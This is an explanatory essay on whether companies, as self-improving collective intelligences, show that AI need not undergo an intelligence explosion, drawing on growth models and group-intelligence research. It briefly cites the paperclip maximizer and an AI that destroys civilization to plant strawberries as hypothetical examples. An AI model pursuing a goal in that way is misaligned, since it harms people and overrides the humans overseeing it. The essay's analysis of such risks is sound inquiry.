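# Organizations as self-improving collective intelligences: why none has exploded, and whether AI firms could

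## What is the argument from organizations?

The argument from organizations uses the history of companies, government departments and research institutes to reason about whether machine intelligence could run away. These organizations do things no single person can do, and people inside them work for decades to improve them, yet none has entered runaway growth in ability. Some people conclude that a self-improving machine probably wouldn't either. Others think that groups of humans have limits a machine would not share. The dispute is less abstract than it used to be. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do much of the work of designing its successor.

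The idea of the runaway machine goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which by implication could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

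The argument from organizations distinguishes recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion, while Good conflated the two. In recursive self-improvement, a system repeatedly uses its abilities to raise those same abilities. In an intelligence explosion, a system's gains in ability make further gains come ever faster. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, and Ord deliberately uses the term broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

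An organization here means a group of people, with their tools and rules, who coordinate their work on shared tasks. The definition includes tools because they contribute to an organization's decisions, as when a pharmacy chain's computers analyze loyalty-card data to help determine what to charge and stock. The idea of an intelligence explosion does not rule out such a system in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed Good's idea at length, chose the word "agency" over "agent" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to include well-coordinated groups.

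### How fast is "ever faster"?

Economists and AI researchers often model the process with one equation:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the system's ability, dI/dt is the rate at which it grows, and c is a constant that scales that rate. The growth exponent, k, determines how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. At k = 0, ability has no effect on the rate, so I grows in a straight line. At k = 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate. When k is above 1, doubling the ability more than doubles the rate.

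Suppose a system starts with I = 1, and c is 0.1 per year. Its ability initially grows at 10% a year whatever the value of k, but its later growth depends on k.

| Growth exponent (k) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Every doubling takes the same time |
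| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Ability becomes infinite at year 10 |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. When k is 2, each takes half as long, so the doublings take 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into ten years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite; the claim is only that the formula might fit well over a large range of abilities before some limit takes over.

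The middle row is the most relevant to companies. At k = 1 the absolute gain grows every year, and a system that starts at 1 passes 22,000 within a century. It doesn't explode, because its doubling time never gets shorter. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024): at 2% growth a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years, and even a system that doubles every two years needs twenty years. By contrast, in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad also describes, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, the thousandfold gain is complete just before the end of month 18, and at month 18 the curve goes to infinity. A firm could therefore grow at a steady rate for generations and become enormous without exploding.

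It also covers growth that an observer could easily mistake for exponential. Suppose k is 1.1 in the example above. The first doubling then takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for steady exponential growth, and after twenty years ability reaches 9.3 instead of 7.4. The formula goes to infinity only in year 100. Few companies have records clean and long enough to distinguish the two curves. The history of organizations can rule out, with some confidence, a k well above 1 over many doublings, but it is much weaker evidence against values just above 1.

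The equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once, but organizations improve in rounds, through budget years, hiring and product cycles. Ord shows that if each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, ability can never reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per round. Suppose k = 2 again, but the system applies its improvements only once a year. Ability is then about 6 in year 10, when the smooth version reaches infinity, and passes 16,000 by year 15. The explosion comes later and ability stays finite, but it still grows very fast. A minimum round length can therefore explain why an organization might take longer to explode, but it can't by itself explain why none has.

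The value of k also depends on what we count as I. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of players' strength. But an Elo rating is, up to some constants, the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Companies have no agreed scale. Revenue, staff, profit per employee and cost per unit can each give a different k for the same firm over the same years, so anyone who reports that organizations do or don't speed up should say which measure they used.

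### The argument in premises

With those definitions the argument is short.

1. Some organizations have abilities that exceed those of any individual.
2. People in these organizations use those abilities to raise the organizations' abilities, and they do it repeatedly.
3. No organization has undergone an intelligence explosion.
4. So superhuman ability together with recursive self-improvement is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

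The first premise is hard to deny for at least some tasks. No one alone could design a modern processor or run an airline, and some writers go further and call the corporation itself a slow AI. The premise also matters for Good's reasoning, which depends on machine design, because organizations already design machines better than any individual can. Plenty of everyday evidence supports the second premise. Managers hire analysts, buy computing power, retrain staff and change reporting lines, and some fund AI research.

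The third premise, that no organization has grown explosively, looks right, at least for explosions large enough to notice. People tend to confuse explosive growth with taking over the world, but a company could in principle grow explosively while its competitors copied every step and kept up. The fact that no company rules the world therefore shows only that none has got far enough ahead of its rivals.

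The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Organizations are a counterexample to the general claim that these two ingredients always suffice for an intelligence explosion, and so to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. AI might still explode because of some third ingredient that organizations lack.

According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, one of the technologist Ramez Naam's objections to a coming singularity is bolder: corporations have not created one yet, and so never will. Branwen is a critic and summarizes the point in half a sentence, so his version may be cruder than Naam's. Still, going from "not yet" to "never" is a large leap, because it assumes that organizations are representative of all self-improving systems, which is the point in dispute.

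Naam also suggests why self-improvement might not lead to an explosion, which the record of organizations alone does not explain. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Then an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2). That successor would be 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and each later one would be less intelligent than the one before. Branwen's essay objects that this assumes fixed resources, when a capable system can acquire more computing power, as humanity has acquired more energy. This is a good objection to Naam's arithmetic, but it makes it more puzzling that no organization has exploded, because a successful company can also buy more of nearly everything.

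A more careful argument uses the premises as a challenge. The usual case for an explosion relies on high ability and self-improvement, and it doesn't depend on the system being software. If it works for an AI, it should also work for Walmart, so anyone who expects an AI to explode but not Walmart should explain the difference. Someone can raise this challenge and still think an AI explosion is quite likely, since possible differences are easy to find. This seems to be the best form of the argument, because its conclusion doesn't go beyond what the premises support and it makes clear what the other side needs to explain.

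Some people argue from the same premises that if a superhuman, self-improving system with inhuman goals is dangerous, then large organizations that compete for money and computing power may already be the danger, and a hypothetical machine is a distraction. But the lack of an explosion among organizations doesn't show that the machine is a distraction. People have had time to study harmful organizations, regulate them and set other organizations against them, largely because organizations' abilities grew slowly. They would not have that time with a machine whose abilities exploded.

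### One organization or the whole economy

Premise 3 is about single organizations. A similar claim about the whole economy would be false, since economic growth accelerated with industrialization and had been accelerating long before that. Ord recounts a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over roughly the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been about proportional to its size, which corresponds to k = 2 in the equation above. Kremer explains this by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better techniques support more people.

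Economic growth accelerated for a very long time without any redesign of the human brain, so collections of ordinary brains can speed up their own growth. This doesn't contradict the premise, because the economy is not an organization, as nobody coordinates it toward shared tasks. Firms themselves may have failed to accelerate partly because their improvements spread. When a company finds a better method, competitors imitate it and employees take it to their next jobs, so much of the gain goes to the rest of the economy.

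The acceleration did not last, at least in population. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made world population infinite by 2026. Projections from 2019 show population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. A long run of accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that the next few doublings will come even faster, for AI as much as for people.

### Ways to resist the argument

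One reply is that organizations are not really superhuman. An oil company beats any engineer at drilling wells, but it is unlikely to also beat the best humans at composing music and proving theorems, and Good's machine was meant to surpass people at everything. Defenders answer that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, and that a company that needs a composer can hire one. This partly answers the objection, but hiring a composer gives the company only that composer's talent, and it is unclear whether a hundred composers would write a better symphony than one.

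Another reply is that organizations do not really improve themselves. Managers can replace and rearrange people but cannot rewrite anyone's brain, whereas an AI might edit its own code or build a successor from scratch. That difference is real, but some organizations do improve the means by which they improve. The developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, use Eclipse to write Eclipse, so a better version helps them with the next one. Their own speed of thought hardly changes, which limits this loop. That is a reason to expect a low k, but not to deny the self-improvement, so this reply tends to become the claim that organizations face special limits.

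That claim is the remaining reply, and those who make it accept all the premises and the conclusion. They argue that organizations have stalled because of limits that do not carry over to AI. People exchange information by talking and typing, which is much slower than communication within a single brain. Employees also have their own aims. Training a second expert takes about as many years as training the first, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained AI model, including its skills.

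These are real differences, and they make this by far the most promising reply. But its defenders also have to show that these limits, and not others, kept k at or below 1. Thorstad expects diminishing returns in AI research, as in most other fields, because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If that is what slowed the organizations down, a company staffed entirely by machines would face the same problem.

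## Are corporations a slow kind of artificial intelligence?

Two science fiction writers argued in December 2017 that corporations are a slow kind of artificial intelligence. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross (2017) called the corporation a very old and very slow AI, invented somewhere between 1553 and 1844. Corporations are artificial, they have goals, and they can replace the people in them, including a chief executive who damages the company, much as a body replaces its cells.

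Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it ends up turning all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. Stross thought revenue was the corporate equivalent of paperclips. A company may exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but if it makes no money, it goes bankrupt or a bigger company takes it over.

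Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts with a similar story from Elon Musk, in which an AI told to pick strawberries destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI behaved like a technology startup. It lacks insight, which he described as the ability to consider whether its current course of action is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have that ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

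The comparison claims both that corporations pursue profit even when this harms people and that they outthink people. Stross and Chiang mostly care about the first claim, and neither expects a runaway machine. Only the second bears directly on an intelligence explosion, because an organization's goals don't determine how well it can improve itself. Even a charity with admirable goals could in principle undergo an intelligence explosion.

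Chiang concluded from the likeness that Silicon Valley's fears about AI, though probably sincere, reflected the habits of the people who held them and not a real threat. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, accepts the likeness but rejects the conclusion. Alexander points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody thinks the existence of stars shows that we will never have fusion power. His objection seems right, because if companies and AIs share a dangerous mechanism, we have reason to worry about both.

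### Can a group have goals?

People often say things like "Microsoft intends to increase its profits." The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that such statements are more than shorthand for what a company's managers intend. He counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, has desires about how they should be, and can act on those desires in line with those beliefs. A company with a sales forecast, a profit target and a budget seems to meet these conditions.

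List argues that economists can't explain what companies do without treating them as agents. Physicists accept that gravity is real because they need it in their explanations, and he thinks we should accept group agents, at least provisionally, for the same reason. This doesn't make every group an agent. We gain nothing by treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent, and even workers on strike are still individuals acting together.

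A company can also reach a position that nobody in it holds. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory only if demand is high enough, the cost is low enough and the permit will come through.

| | Enough demand? | Low enough cost? | Permit likely? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
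| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three conditions and follows the results, it builds a factory that every director opposes. If it votes directly on the factory, it rejects the project even though a majority thinks each condition is met. To stay consistent, the board has to overrule its members on something, so polling them on a question won't always reveal the board's position on it. Results of this kind support List and Pettit's view in *Group agency* (2011) that corporate agents really exist over and above the people who compose them.

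List even calls group agents a special case of AI, with people as the hardware. So Stross's phrase is defensible, but being an agent doesn't take much intelligence. Many animals and some fairly simple robots are agents, and so is the board in the example, even though the factory it built may well have been useless.

### Do companies maximize profit?

The best argument that they do is natural selection. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers described corporations as intelligent agents, five years before Stross did. He argued that the corporations that survive competition are the ones that focus on accumulating and protecting wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar prediction about future corporations run by AIs. Those with bad internal governance would waste their resources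 and run out of money and computing power, and the survivors would be those pursuing a coherent set of goals.

But a company only has to do well enough to survive, so its staff have a lot of room to pursue their own aims. Economists call the resulting loss the agency problem. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page by Yudkowsky, gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for fear of personal legal liability. Other executives are lazy despite competition. And even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Stross accepts some of this, since he lists several agendas that a company has besides its official one, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

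The law is also looser than people often assume. In 1919 a Michigan court held, in a case against Ford, that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But Kuipers concludes from later cases and legal scholarship that directors may also consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company that owns coastal property could justify spending on climate change.

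So companies pursue profit, but they are far from maximizing it. Managers who spend the gains on bigger offices aren't reinvesting them, and this agency problem slows growth. It can prevent an explosion only if the share of gains that people waste rises as the company becomes more capable. A company that always wastes half its gains has half the constant c in the growth equation but the same exponent k, so it would still explode if k were above 1.

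### Three kinds of superintelligence

The claim that corporations are superhuman in ability has some respectable support. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes corporations and governments as entities with superhuman capabilities whose harms the law has had to deal with for centuries. But there is more than one way to be superhuman, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes:

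- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it gets better when someone adds more of them or organizes them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, as humans can do work that other animals can't.

Companies come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, points out that they don't fully qualify, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group. Still, a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. It isn't superhumanly fast, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. The website says companies probably lack superhuman quality of thought too, and that ten thousand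 average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. That can't be tested, but it's hard to see how they would have divided up the work.

### Airliners and Go

Yudkowsky's page on Arbital makes the same point. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had had to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player play, and it probably wouldn't have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion.

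Companies are well suited to building airliners because the work can be divided among teams. One team designs the wing, another the engines and a third the electronics, and engineers can test many of the parts separately before assembling them. The work is all of a kind that humans can do, but the company's breadth is superhuman because nobody could learn all of those specialties in one lifetime.

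Go can't be divided like that, because the value of a move depends on the whole board and on what the player plans to do next. A company therefore can't assign each corner to a different department. It can ask many people for a move and choose the best suggestion, but this has diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent ideas will then score about 115 on average, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 132, so the tenfold increase from a hundred people to a thousand adds about seven points.

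Even that is optimistic, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to recognize the best one. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it turned out to be one of the strongest moves of the match. If an employee had suggested it, the company's other players would probably have voted it down.

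Yudkowsky also cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, beat a large crowd who voted on their moves over the internet. The result suggests that many people working together may still not match one exceptional player. It doesn't show that the crowd gained nothing by cooperating, since most of its members would have lost much sooner on their own.

Speed is limited for a related reason. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours consist of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. If coordination took no time, ten people could finish in 190 hours and a hundred people in 109, but no number of people could finish in under 100. A company can do far more work per year than a person can, but it can't complete a chain of dependent steps any faster than its members can.

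In practice, companies are usually slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react immediately, but only at the speed of one person. The company can only add things it worked out beforehand, such as procedures and incentives, and those may have taken months or years.

This slowness sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. In Ord's model, that alone would only delay an explosion, so the lack of superhuman speed can't fully explain why no company has had one.

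The difference between airliners and Go may explain more. Yudkowsky thinks high-level corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. He notes that very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes and the prices combine what they know. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had recognized for years.

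This evidence is anecdotal, and neither source reports how often companies get their strategy right. A jump in the share price shows only that investors, who are also a large group, judged better than the board. The argument from organizations requires only that a company outdo any individual at some things, which it can do while still making obvious mistakes. The commenter applies a stricter test, concluding that corporations aren't superintelligences because people can often see better strategies than the ones corporations follow.

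But if Yudkowsky is right about strategy, a company could double its engineering ability without getting better at deciding how to improve itself, because deciding how to reorganize a company is a strategic problem. That would mean a low k. Some of the work of improving a company can be divided among many people, as when a thousand engineers each make a different machine in a factory more efficient. How low k is would depend on how much of the work resembles designing an airliner, and I don't think anyone has measured that.

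### Counting the computers

Go is arguably an unfair test, because Boeing doesn't need to play it and the example leaves out the company's computers. A company that needed to win at Go could write a program instead of relying on its employees' talent for the game.

That is roughly what happened. A company, Google's DeepMind, built AlphaGo, which beat Lee six years after the date in Yudkowsky's example. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, became the world's best player within days by playing against itself, as Chiang mentions in his essay. The Go example leaves out a real strength of organizations. DeepMind's employees could divide up the work of building a machine that plays Go, even though they couldn't divide up a game.

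The point that Boeing doesn't need to play Go is less convincing. Companies don't need to be good at irrelevant tasks, but they all need a strategy, and Yudkowsky thinks they are weakest at strategy.

Counting a company's computers as part of the company is fair, but it changes what the comparison can show. If a company is superhuman at Go because it owns a superhuman Go program, we learn about AI from its success, and very little about groups of people. Most of the history in which no organization exploded also comes from companies that had no such programs, so the more of a company's ability comes from its AI, the less we can use that history to predict what the company will do next.

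Another possibility doesn't depend on computers. A reader of the AISafety.info article suggests that many human-level minds, interacting in the right structure, could emulate a greater mind, so that an organization would gain more than the sum of work done in parallel. The Go example doesn't rule this out, because a company that picks its best player uses little structure. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least the 1920s, and their experiments test the idea better than imaginary games do.

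## Does a bigger group think better?

Psychologists have asked whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, and whether groups get cleverer as they grow. Most of their experiments use groups of two to six people who work together for a few hours, so they are better evidence about committees than about companies. But companies make many decisions in committees, and some of the reasons small groups stop gaining from extra members also apply to large ones.

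### Is there an IQ for groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, which checks whether a few underlying quantities can account for many test scores. They start with the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. If most of the tests correlate, one weighted sum of the scores, roughly the first factor, can capture a large part of the differences between people. For individuals, this factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variance (a measure of how widely scores differ), and psychologists call it general intelligence.

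In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues applied the method to 699 people in small groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance and the second for 18%. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were 44% and 20%.

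The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because it mostly restates a modest correlation between tasks. With five tasks, the first factor accounts for at least 20% of the variance even if the tasks are unrelated. If m tasks have an average correlation of r, the first factor's share is about (1 + (m − 1)r)/m. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, and (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5 is 42%.

More surprisingly, a group's score on this factor had little to do with its members' own intelligence. It had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Average intelligence therefore accounts for only about 2% of the differences between groups (0.15 squared). Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in the groups whose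 members wore badges that recorded speech). The factor also predicted how well groups in the first study later played checkers against a computer (0.52), which average intelligence did not reliably predict.

The eyes test may not separate people well, however, because most score near the top, as *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) points out. It also probably measures something broader than the ability to read faces, since in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014) it predicted performance as well in groups that could only type to each other as in face-to-face groups.

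If the result is right, it matters for self-improvement, because Woolley and her co-authors suggest that a group's intelligence would be much easier to raise than a person's. A manager can, for instance, stop the loudest person from taking over a meeting. But gains of this kind run out, because speaking time can't be made any more equal once everyone has the same share.

### The dispute

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that two statistical artifacts had inflated the correlations between tasks. Some groups may not have tried, which would lower all their scores and make unrelated tasks look related. Members also bring their own abilities to every task, so some of the correlation may come from the individuals rather than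 the group.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the other half of the claim in 2017, with three new studies of 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group scores, and for 100% of the underlying group factor in a model that combined two of the studies. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better. But the studies covered only 106 groups, and some of the tasks, such as filling in missing letters, resembled items from ordinary IQ tests, which probably made individual IQ a better predictor of the results.

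The original team has replied twice. Woolley, Kim and Malone argued in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) that the data did not support the two artifacts. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how the group worked together was about twice as important as skill.

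Pooling studies makes a result more precise, but it can't remove a bias they share. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley and her collaborators. Woolley's team reproduced the group factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The correlation between members' average IQ and the group factor was 0.32 in the independent work and 0.10 in the team's own. This pattern is worrying, but it doesn't show that the team is wrong. About 80% of the studies had too few groups to reliably detect effects of the expected size, and some independent researchers used as few as three tasks.

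Even the idea of a single factor now has less support. *High-performing teams* (2024) tested 85 university students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) prefer a hierarchy of three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their data come from 22 studies, with the same totals as in 2021.

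The evidence still supports a fairly modest claim, that groups that do well on one task tend to do a bit better on others. Rowe and colleagues counted 171 correlations between pairs of group tasks, and 95% of them were positive. The group factor also predicts performance on later tasks, with an average correlation of 0.26, though seven of the eight samples behind that number come from the original team. The claim that members' intelligence barely matters looks much weaker. Rowe and colleagues combined three earlier meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance, so paying to hire clever people is probably worthwhile for companies.

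All of this concerns why one small group outperforms another, not whether a group of fifty would outperform a group of five.

### Eight people on a rope

The oldest experiments on group size tested physical effort, not thinking. In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled, alone and together. In the best-known figures from his 1913 report, each member of a pair pulled 93% as hard as a person alone. In groups of three it was 85%, and in groups of eight 49%. The combined pull of eight people was therefore about the same as that of four people pulling separately, and no greater than that of a group of seven.

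In another series from the same report, people pulled with a force of about 85 kilograms alone, 65 each in groups of seven, and 61 each in groups of fourteen. Doubling the group from seven to fourteen nearly doubled the total. Output per person fell in both series, but only the first suggests that additional people soon become useless.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner explained such results in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). In his account, a group's actual output is what its members could achieve under ideal conditions, minus what they lose through faulty process. He divided these losses into those of motivation and those of coordination. People try less hard when nobody can see how much each contributes, and they coordinate imperfectly, for instance by pulling at slightly different moments or angles.

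In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated lost motivation from lost coordination by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. In groups of six, each student produced only 36% as much sound as they did alone. When students wearing blindfolds and headphones shouted alone but believed five others were shouting with them, they reached 74%. Nobody could get in their way, so the drop from 100% to 74% was due to lost motivation. The further drop to 36% was due to lost coordination, which accounted for a larger loss (38 percentage points) than lost motivation did (26).

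### How many people does a puzzle need?

Thinking together gives groups an advantage that rope-pulling doesn't, because one member's good idea can serve everyone. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave people a puzzle about ferrying couples across a river. Three of 21 individuals solved it, compared with three of five groups of four. That looks like a triumph for discussion, but Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon pointed out in 1955 that a group also has more chances to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If each person solves it with probability p, and the group always recognizes a correct solution, then n people solve it with probability

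1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 3/21 and four people, this gives 46%, or a little over two groups in five. Three of Shaw's five groups succeeded, which is close enough that she could have got her result without any benefit from discussion.

Some groups do beat this standard. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) asked students to crack a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. They could propose sums in letters, see the answers, and guess at the code. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, which supports the idea that people can achieve more by interacting than by working separately. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, apparently because a fourth and fifth person had little to add once three were checking each other's reasoning.

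Talking can make groups worse at brainstorming. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that people produce fewer ideas together than the same number of people produce separately, largely because only one person can speak at a time. In 1992, Brent Gallupe and colleagues found that larger groups gained much more from their size when people could type their ideas simultaneously instead of speaking. At least part of the limit on group brainstorming therefore comes from speech rather than a shortage of ideas.

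Researchers can also combine people's answers by vote, without any discussion. In *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019) paid online workers to answer questions from an intelligence test. They assembled virtual groups of 1 to 24 workers, who never communicated, and took the most popular answer to each question. With one answer per question, the resulting IQ score was average. With six, it rose to about 115, and further answers added less.

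Fifty of the workers answered all 60 questions, so each virtual group could be compared with its own members. The pooled answers beat the average member in groups of more than six, but they didn't beat the best member at any group size. An earlier study by Yoram Bachrach and colleagues had found that pooled answers did beat the best individual. The test that Vercammen and colleagues used may have been too easy for the best members to show such a gain. Still, voting is a weak way to combine minds, because it can only select an answer that some member already has, whereas Laughlin's students could build on each other's attempts.

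### Why averages stop improving

The usual way to combine a group's estimates is to average them. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that fairgoers' combined guess at the weight of an ox came within 1% of the truth. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancelled out.

The cancelling depends on independence. Suppose each person's estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. We can then treat each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over n people divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the shared part alone. The typical error of the average is therefore

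σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For people who are each typically off by 10 units, it works out as follows.

| People | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

If people's errors are independent, a group a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, the first ten people nearly halve the error and the next 990 barely reduce it further. A crowd whose errors have correlation ρ can never be more accurate than 1/ρ people with independent errors, which in this case is five people.

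A correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' errors isn't high when they went to similar universities, read the same reports and know what the boss thinks. Communication can raise it. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 that when people saw each other's estimates, the estimates converged but the crowd became no more accurate. Copies of one AI model would presumably share even more of their errors. A company can lower the correlation by hiring people with different backgrounds or collecting opinions before a meeting, and this may well help more than hiring another thousand similar analysts.

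Adding voters can make a group's decisions better or worse. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, 11 voters get it right about 75% of the time and 101 voters about 98%. But on a misleading question that each voter gets right only 40% of the time, 11 voters are right about 25% of the time and 101 voters about 2%. Real committees face a mixture of easy and misleading questions, so the best size may well be moderate. Mirta Galesic and colleagues reached that conclusion in 2018 because, in their analysis, large groups lost more accuracy on hard tasks than they gained on easy ones.

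### Kasparov against the World

The chess game that Yudkowsky cites was a famous attempt to get a crowd to think together. Starting in June 1999, Garry Kasparov played White on a Microsoft website against the World, a team that anyone could join by voting on moves. The team had 24 hours to choose each move, and the move with the most votes was played. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and four young chess players recommended moves as official advisers. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

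The World played far better than an average voter would have. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game, and the position stayed close well into the endgame. But for about forty moves in a row, the voters chose the move recommended by one adviser, the 15-year-old American champion Irina Krush. Near the end, a delay kept one of her recommendations off the website, and the voters chose a weaker move in an already very difficult position. This is roughly what we would expect if the vote mainly served to identify the best adviser.

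That description is a little unfair to the crowd, because Krush wasn't working alone. She collected analysis from the game's public forum and from other strong players, and organized it into a tree of possible continuations. Michael Nielsen argues in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) that this let the World play better than any of its members could have. He is probably right, since Krush alone would have been a heavy underdog against Kasparov, though having a day per move and chess computers also improved the World's play.

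Much of the gain seems to have come from a few people who examined different variations and shared what they found. Choosing a chess move is hard to divide among many people, but checking variations is easier to divide and takes some skill to do usefully. The tens of thousands who only voted added little. Kasparov admitted to reading the World's forum during the game, which may have reduced the benefit of discussing its plans so openly.

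### Can diversity beat ability?

If shared errors stop a group from improving, a varied group should sometimes beat a group of the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed to have proved this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

In a simulation, solvers searched for a high value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tried them in order, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and got stuck when none did. In a team, the next solver continued from where the last one got stuck, until nobody could move. Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, and teams of ten random solvers about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

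Their theorem is more general. It assumes that each solver sometimes misses the best point but never makes things worse, that one type of solver is the best on average, and that wherever the team gets stuck short of the best point, some type of solver can improve on it. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough random team will almost surely outperform an equally large team of the best individuals drawn from a big enough pool.

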